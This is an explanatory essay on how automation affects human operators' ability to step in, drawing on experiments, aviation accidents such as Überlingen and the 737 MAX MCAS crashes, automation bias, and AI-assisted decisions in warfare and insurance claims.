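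The improvement in routine performance is well supported. The other three results point in the expected direction, but many of the experiments showed no effect or the opposite one. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to reach significance. The result for situation awareness is weaker still because, in some experiments, the researchers inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice, instead of asking people directly what was going on. That makes it hard to show that poor awareness caused the errors.

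The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also selected an action. Average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the action themselves. If they are right, a trader's ability to step in would suffer more when software starts choosing the orders than when it only produces better forecasts. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and some of the six experiments did not measure performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is based on very few studies.

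### Twelve seconds in air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in seconds. In the experiment, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulation. They accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off aircraft leaving it, and looked for conflicts, pairs of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They could resolve a conflict by selecting both aircraft, which made one of them climb.

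After training and half an hour of manual practice, half the students worked with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher degree. The lower degree highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones were in conflict and act. The higher degree found and resolved the conflicts, leaving only a log entry. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. The automation missed the same six conflicts in both groups.

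Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical airliner's speed, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum horizontal separation. This delay was the clear disadvantage of higher automation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = .14), although this doesn't show that they were equally accurate. However, students with the lower degree more often intervened when two aircraft would have passed safely.

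It is less clear why the students with the higher degree of automation were slower. Those with the lower degree had been judging converging aircraft throughout the session, so they had more practice and more reason to look at the map. Students with the higher degree trusted their automation more. They also reported slightly less workload and engagement, though neither difference was clearly significant. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. Their experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's argument that more automation leads to a later response, but it does not show which of the steps in between caused the delay.

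The automation also failed on one conflict in five, which gave the students reason to keep checking it. Most companies would not rely on a system that failed so often. A supervisor whose system fails once a year has much less reason to check, and might take far longer than 12 extra seconds to notice a failure. But a professional controller has years of practice, while the students had learned the task that day.

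### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among professionals. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, using a computerised system that helped them carry out operating procedures. Each crew worked manually and with three degrees of automation. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close another valve to block the flow. The fault mattered again later, when the plant was in more serious trouble.

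The crews' situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. They advised designers to be cautious when applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, not part of the automated system that guided crews through procedures. If that system keeps working, a more automated version might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They argue that to test the lumberjack effect, the researchers needed the procedure system to stop working or recommend a wrong step.

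Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow, because the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure from continuing even though the software had no fault. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions. Similarly, in trading, a bug in a trend-following algorithm is a failure of the automation itself, but the algorithm can also become useless because hardly anyone is willing to trade. Either way, the trader has to step in. Still, Wickens and colleagues are right that an experiment on one kind of failure can't show what happens in the other, especially when the supervisor must first realise that the program is wrong.

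The measure of situation awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators may also have known more by the end of the scenario than when the fault appeared. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the fault came up repeatedly, so the operators had to keep using what they knew about it. They also point out that the meta-analysis accepted some very indirect measures of awareness. The criticisms of both sides seem fair, so situation awareness is the weakest evidence on either side.

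Eight crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect on performance. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size (its power). That makes a large effect less likely, but the analysis could still have missed a smaller one. The extra data also don't resolve the objection about what failed.

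The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved and working with the automation as its degree rose. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the crews may have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it. The ratings can't show that performance suffered, but experienced operators may sense a risk that a test of eight crews in a few scenarios would not reveal.

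Wickens and colleagues also complain that the study did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the whole trade-off. That matters to a designer deciding whether automation's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but less to the question of whether automation makes people worse at stepping in. They add that aviation accident reports often mention the same problems. These reports show that experienced pilots can lose track of what their automation is doing. But the reports don't include the flights on which crews with the same automation recovered, so they can't show whether a higher degree of automation made failure more likely.

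The laboratory experiments better isolate the effect of automation because researchers can change its degree while keeping the task the same. But their participants are mostly beginners doing simplified work. The nuclear experiment is much closer to real work, but it covers only one aid and one family of faults. Together, the experiments support the claim that higher automation can slow a person's response when the automation itself fails. They don't show that it always slows trained professionals, and nobody can use them to predict how many seconds it would add to a trader's response.

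### Losing skill over months and years

A laboratory session is too short to test Bainbridge's fear that experts will lose their skills, and the students in the air traffic experiment had no long-established skill to lose. To detect skill loss, researchers need to test experts without the machine before they start using it and again after they have used it for some time.

Medicine is now a main area of concern. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 article, describes how a doctor may stop looking for information independently and rely on the machine's answer. Language models make this easier because they can explain an answer fluently even when the evidence is uncertain. The doctor may still make final decisions every day but get less practice at reaching them unaided.

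The article reports that wrong AI prompts have increased false positives in radiology and pathology and led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses. This is evidence that people follow bad advice while using the AI, but not that they have lost skill, since the same doctors might do well once it is off.

Colonoscopy offers a clearer test of whether doctors lose skill after working with automation. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, with or without software that marks suspicious areas. The orthopaedic article lists colonoscopy among the fields where people have observed overreliance, and a 2025 study examined colonoscopists who had worked with AI. The most informative comparison is between unaided examinations before and after the doctors got used to the software. If they found adenomas in fewer patients afterwards, lost skill would be one explanation.

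A decline could have other explanations. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have used AI for the difficult cases and worked unaided on the rest. They might also have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would help to rule out changes that affected everyone, and random assignment would be better still. Researchers would also have to follow the doctors for longer to learn whether a decline was permanent or disappeared after a few weeks of unaided practice. Employers would need to know this to decide whether a short refresher course would be enough.

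Trainees pose a separate problem because they may never acquire the skill. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors can't detect this. Researchers would need to compare people who trained with the software to people who trained without it, and test both groups unaided.

### What can keep people able to step in

The simplest remedy is less automation. In the air traffic experiment, students responded sooner when the system highlighted possible conflicts and left them to act. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody et al., 2022) cites earlier drone research in which performance improved most when the system acted only with the operator's consent. Manual control did not reduce the operators' workload, and high automation left them too little involved.

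Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so we can't conclude that a middle level is always best. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that a person can take over. A trading firm could follow this advice for a basket that trades a few times a day, but not for orders that an algorithm sends within milliseconds, because a trader couldn't approve them in time.

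Adaptive automation changes the division of work during use, so the person doesn't have to work at one degree of automation all day. The system needs a signal for when to change. It could react to falling performance, but by then the person is already struggling. Heart rate or eye movements might give an earlier warning, though researchers are unsure how reliably they indicate a person's mental state. Griffiths and colleagues investigated self-ratings instead, asking students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

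When students rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40. A one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36, perhaps because students who trusted the automation more had learned what to expect from it. These relationships did not differ detectably between the two degrees of automation.

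The results make it hard to choose how to adjust automation for an overloaded person. Less automation might help them stay involved, but it adds work when their workload is already making them miss conflicts. More automation relieves the load but may leave them slower to respond if it fails. An adaptive system might do better to postpone other tasks. Griffiths and colleagues proposed such systems but did not test one, and their evidence for the signals is inconsistent. Rising trust had predicted slower responses in an earlier study with the higher degree of automation, but the new experiment did not reproduce that result.

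Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practice regularly, either by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, by training on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to concentrate on general strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work. A manager may find that budget hard to defend after several years without a failure.

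Better displays can help without changing who does what. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparent automation, which shows the user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without added workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised its actions. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had fitted the extra information into the main display. Li's results in trading were similarly mixed. About half of the experiments were military, many of them about drones.

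A checking tool goes further by letting the supervisor test the automation's work. Bowden and Loft, who also worked on the air traffic experiment, have studied optional tools for this. But checking takes effort. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

A tool is more likely to help if it replaces a long investigation with a quick comparison. For Li's trend-following algorithm, it could show the number of shares the rule should have bought beside the number the firm bought. A trader who saw 6,000 next to 9,000 would notice a fault that the random order sizes might otherwise conceal. The expected figure would have to come from a separate program, since a bug that corrupted the orders could corrupt the check too. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that this program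 should also alert the trader when the figures differ, because a trader who has seen them match every day for a year will probably have stopped looking.

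## Machines with the authority to overrule their operators

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it in time. When designers doubt that anyone will, they may let the machine act by itself, even when that means overruling a trained operator. A simple example is a hard block on a trader's order, which the law sometimes requires. Aviation has the best-documented cases, because flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the machine and the crew each did, second by second.

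### Warning the operator or acting alone

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) analysed whether a car should warn its driver or act itself. In the first case, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver doesn't respond. The computer in the driver's car has to judge both that the road is unsafe and that the driver isn't braking. It can then sound a warning or apply the brakes.

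A warning works only if the driver responds in time, so its chance of preventing an accident is automatic braking's chance multiplied by the chance of a timely response. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer detects the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time. If the two detections fail independently, automatic braking prevents about 94% of these accidents. If 60% of drivers respond to a warning in time, warnings prevent about 56%.

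A system that warns the driver and one that brakes automatically make the same number of false alarms, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. The braking system can reduce its false alarms by collecting information for longer before it decides. A warning system can't wait as long, because the driver needs time to react.

In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't seen a faster car coming up from behind. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver can't override it. "Soft protection" makes the wheel stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Hard protection prevents more accidents, but when the computer is wrong, hard protection also blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would allow. Such mistakes are more likely here than with braking, because a computer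 can easily detect whether a driver is pressing the brake but has to infer an intention to change lanes from signs such as glances in the mirror.

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested both cases in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

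### A rule for when the machine should act

Inagaki and Sheridan compared the probabilities of outcomes without weighing how bad each outcome would be. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, chose between a person and a machine by expected value, which they calculated from each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, how common failures are, and how good or bad each outcome would be. A simpler expected-value calculation gives a rule for a single decision.

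Suppose a machine has detected an apparent danger. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real and *h* the chance that the person acts in time. Let *D* be the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and *A* the loss if the machine acts needlessly. Assume that the machine's action always works when the danger is real, and that the person never acts needlessly. If the machine acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it leaves the matter to the person, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *h*)*D*. The machine should therefore act alone when

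(1 − *p*)*A* < *p*(1 − *h*)*D*.

With *p* = 0.9, *h* = 0.6, *D* = 100 and *A* = 20, acting has an expected loss of 2 and leaving the decision to the person has an expected loss of 36, so the machine should act. If *p* falls to 0.01 and *A* rises to 100, the expected losses become 99 and 0.4, so the machine should leave the decision to the person. The fall in *p* alone would reverse the result, because with *A* still at 20 the expected losses would be 19.8 and 0.4.

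The rule agrees with Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis where the two overlap. If the computer is never wrong, *p* is 1, needless action adds no expected harm, and the machine should act unless the person is certain to do so. The factor (1 − *h*) is the gap they found between a warning and an action. The rule also counts the harm from the computer's mistakes, which they discussed but did not calculate.

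*p* can be much lower than the detector's accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe situations, but danger is present in just one situation in 1,000. In 100,000 situations, it would detect 99 dangers and give 999 false alarms, so *p* after an alarm is only about 9%. With the first example's values for the other quantities, the machine should act only if *p* is above one third, so with this detector it should only give a warning.

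Letting the operator cancel the machine's actions reduces the expected harm from needless ones. If the operator cancels a fraction *c* of needless actions before they do harm, the left side of the rule becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*A*. But in the second example, the machine is nearly always wrong and its errors can destroy the aircraft, so even an operator who cancels 90% of needless actions leaves an expected loss of 9.9 against 0.4. Operators may also cancel actions that were necessary.

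Neither assumption always holds. People sometimes brake or pull up needlessly, which strengthens the case for the machine, but machines sometimes fail to avert a real danger, which weakens it. The value of *h* depends heavily on the time available. According to Inagaki, if an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin stopping.

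Experiments on who should decide when automation takes over a task have had mixed results. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed another task more efficiently when they made this choice themselves. In another, letting the computer choose seemed better when workload could change suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should have. People may therefore be least likely to ask for help when *h* is already low.

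### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air Force testers quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Pilots may lose their bearings, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out because a tight turn drains blood from the brain, and a warning is of little use to a pilot who has passed out.

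The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in September 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is barely enough time left to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe. A conscious pilot can override the recovery from the control stick.

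Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. Two other F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install the system. Popular Science describes two later flights over Nevada, about six months apart, in which pilots lost consciousness and the software recovered the aircraft. In the first, the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

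The totals vary with the date of the count and the aircraft included. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Each count depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time.

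The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. But a count of saves leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, and calculating *p* requires counting those too.

Even so, the rule clearly favours the machine. If the pilot is unconscious, *h* is zero, and *D* is the loss of the pilot and the aircraft. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of flying, though it could do more harm in combat or close formation. With *D* = 100 and *A* = 20, the machine should act if the danger is more than about 17% likely to be real. If a fully alert pilot would avoid the ground 98% of the time, that threshold rises to more than 90%. The system can't always detect whether the pilot is alert, but waiting until the last moment helps in either case, because by then the danger is more likely to be real and an alert pilot who was going to pull up has usually done so.

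### The Überlingen collision

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, can overrule an air traffic controller only if the pilots follow it, so its authority depends on rules and training. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft whose crews had learned different rules for responding to it collided over southern Germany.

According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS uses signals from nearby aircraft to calculate the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it announces traffic 48 seconds before that point and tells the crew to climb or descend at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The designers expected crews to respond immediately, without asking the controller.

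A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off the direct telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual collision alert. A German controller who saw the danger tried to call him eleven times. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

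| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS tells it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
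| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

A copilot aboard the Tupolev, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then wrongly told them that the other aircraft was on their right. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

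Either TCAS or the controller alone could have prevented the Überlingen collision. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend. Both intervened, and each made the other's solution dangerous. The decision rule doesn't account for this because it treats the machine and the person as alternatives.

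TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions. One required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. This prevented repeated reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. The two aircraft descended together, so they never met the conditions.

The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The Boeing operator's training followed FAA guidance, which gave priority to TCAS. International rules did not resolve the conflict, and one passage allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot in this position has no better information than TCAS.

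The danger of obeying a controller over TCAS was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Law (2002) was preparing a set of incidents for *ACAS Bulletin*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, when the Überlingen collision happened. In one of these incidents, a controller's instruction also contradicted the TCAS advice, and Law concluded that all crews should follow TCAS.

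In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets these rules, adopted changes on 13 March 2003, and they took effect on 27 November. The changes stressed that pilots should follow TCAS and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A version of the software published in 2008 also allowed more reversals.

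The case for this order of priority is strong. When TCAS gives an instruction, the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have probably failed, and little time remains. A needless response typically moves the aircraft only 300 to 500 feet. But the new rules did not let the controller see the instructions TCAS had given the pilots. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, because a radio report can come too late or go unheard.

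### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. To meet certification requirements for handling, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

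On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigation found that one sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times using the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to offset MCAS.

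A single MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pressing the trim switches interrupted it, but if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic nose-down trim, did not stop MCAS. The pilots could stop it for good with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they had to recognise the problem from its effects.

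The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta safely. The switches could therefore work, but one success with a third pilot present was weak evidence that any two pilots would find them in time.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots used the switches, but the nose was already too low, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew couldn't turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. The engines were still at takeoff power, which added to the speed. Electric power to the stabiliser later came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

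Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other effects of a failed sensor, which on the accident flights included a shaking control column and warnings about unreliable instruments. In terms of the rule, Boeing had treated *c*, the chance of cancelling in time, as close to 1 without testing it under those conditions.

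The second numerical example, with *p* = 0.01 and *A* = 100, illustrates the danger of acting on a faulty sensor, though the figures aren't estimates for MCAS. Setting *D* at 100 overstates the case for letting the machine act, because MCAS was there to improve handling in unusual conditions, and failing to act would normally have done far less harm than a crash. After a pilot had corrected MCAS several times, another reading from the same sensor also provided little new evidence that the danger was real.

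Regulators allowed the aircraft to return to service from November 2020, after Boeing had changed both the software and the training.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Two sensors; no activation if they disagree too much |
| Authority | Repeated movements of up to 2.5 degrees | One activation for each high-angle event |
| Pilot's control | Trim switches interrupted it; cutout switches stopped it | Pilots can also always counter it with the control column |
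| Pilot's knowledge | No description in the manual | Description and simulator training |

### What separates the good cases from the bad

Independent sensors raise *p*. If each of two sensors reads falsely high on one flight in 10,000, and they fail independently, both do so on one flight in 100 million. Requiring them to agree also means that a fault in either one disables the system, which happens on about two flights in 10,000. That trade-off suits MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. It would suit ground collision avoidance less well, because an unconscious pilot has no other protection. A second sensor also protects much less against false readings if the same mechanic calibrated both sensors wrongly.

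TCAS was independent in a different way. A 1967 airline industry specification required airborne collision avoidance systems not to depend on air traffic control. This is why TCAS still worked at Überlingen when the controller's alert and telephones did not. The same separation also meant that the controller did not know what instructions the pilots had received from TCAS. Sources of evidence should be independent, but the people acting on them need to know about each other's actions.

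Limits on a machine's authority reduce *A*, and they have to cover everything the machine can do over time. A crew could recover from one movement of the stabiliser but not from a series of them. Auto GCAS makes one recovery and returns control to the pilot, and TCAS normally commands a small change of height.

A cancel control matters most when the operator may have information that the machine lacks. A fighter pilot may have good reason to fly low, so an override is valuable even though an unconscious pilot can't use it. The control must also work in the situation the machine has created, which the manual wheel on Flight 302 did not. Designers should test it after the machine has made its mistake, with the alarms sounding and the operator not expecting the fault.

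Operators also need to know which instruction to follow when an automated system's conflicts with a person's. Being told that the system existed would have helped the Lion Air pilots, but it was not enough for the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. They had trained on TCAS, but their manual ranked its instructions below the controller's.

By these standards, a hard block on an oversized order is easy to justify, because a trader who is wrongly blocked can usually send a smaller order. Software that closes a trader's positions without asking needs much better evidence, because the trader may not be able to reopen them at the same price.

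## Experts who keep the decision but follow the machine

A machine with no authority to act can still determine the outcome if the expert defers to it. Deference is harder to detect than an override because the records list a person as the decision-maker each time. It isn't always a mistake, since the machine may be right. It does the most harm when the expert has evidence that the machine is wrong, or could easily find some.

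### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems the system has not flagged, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, as when a trader approves a suggested order that is ten times too large. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a trader overlooks a growing position because no alarm has sounded.

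Much of the early evidence came from cockpits. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a flight simulation in which pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed the advice, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The percentages alone don't show how firm this result is, because a difference this large could easily be chance with four pilots in each group but hardly with 40.

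The average effect in medicine looks smaller. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of commission errors by 26%. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

Experience does not reliably protect experts from relying too much on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the software. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

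Researchers disagree about why people follow the machine. Some think people do it to save the effort of looking for evidence, and others think people trust the machine too much. Experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues suggest that the reason depends on how hard the evidence is to get. When all the relevant information was in plain view, participants who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to comply with wrong recommendations. When participants had to search for the information, this belief mattered less than how much effort they put into searching.

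Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction from this disagreement. They call automation bias weak if a person never looks at readily available contrary evidence, and strong if the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare weak bias to negligence, but strong bias worries them more because the expert has given up the duty to exercise judgement. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

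### When checking or disagreeing costs too much

Even an unbiased expert may follow the machine for lack of time to check its output. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer can check 40 cases in an eight-hour day. If the employer sends 200, the reviewer can check 40 properly and approve the rest unread, or spend 2.4 minutes on each.

The Israel Defense Forces used a system called Lavender during the Gaza War to produce lists of potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this as wrongful use, or malicious misuse, of the system. Some writers have called it automation bias, but they argue that people who had no time to verify a recommendation can't be said to have ignored the evidence. The distinction matters for the remedy as well as for the blame, because training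 analysts to be more sceptical won't help if they still have only a few seconds for each target.

The health insurer Cigna faces a similar accusation. Its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, in a process that used AI, according to a ProPublica review cited in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. A lawsuit alleges that the doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. If that is true, the doctors had the power to approve each claim but can't have read the patient's records.

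Disagreeing with the machine also takes more work than agreeing with it. A 2018 French report on AI, led by Cédric Villani, pointed out that it is easier for a judge to accept an algorithm's warning about a prisoner than to study the prisoner's record and decide on release. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that child welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the software's.

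A calculation with invented figures shows how this extra work can change a decision. A clinician thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong. An error would cause the clinician 10 units of trouble, whether it came from following the software or departing from it. On average, following brings 6 units of trouble and departing brings 4, so the clinician should depart. But if every departure requires a written justification that adds 3 units of trouble, departing brings 7. The clinician now follows an answer they believe is probably wrong, and would depart only if they were more than 65% sure that it was wrong.

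A target can raise that threshold much further. If the employer also penalises each departure by another 5 units, the clinician needs to be more than 90% sure. The penalty applies even if the clinician is right, so it discourages good departures as well as bad ones. By contrast, in 2000 Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants they had made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

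### The nH Predict case

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, concerns such a target. UnitedHealthcare sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide government-funded health benefits to older Americans. Its sister company naviHealth manages the care members receive after leaving hospital, including stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth Group in May 2020.

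naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. According to the complaint, as Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes it, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should go home.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. The complaint states that after he had spent a month in a nursing facility, his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, UnitedHealthcare said he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. The insurer rejected his appeal. He stayed in the facility until he died about a year later, and paid about $150,000. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering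 from a stroke. His doctor had recommended 100 days of care, but the insurer initially stopped paying after 20 days and, after an appeal, stopped at 40.

The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its doctors' judgement and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. The allegation about staff draws on reporting by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT claimed that managers aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average over many patients, an employee could have given one patient extra days only by cutting someone else's stay.

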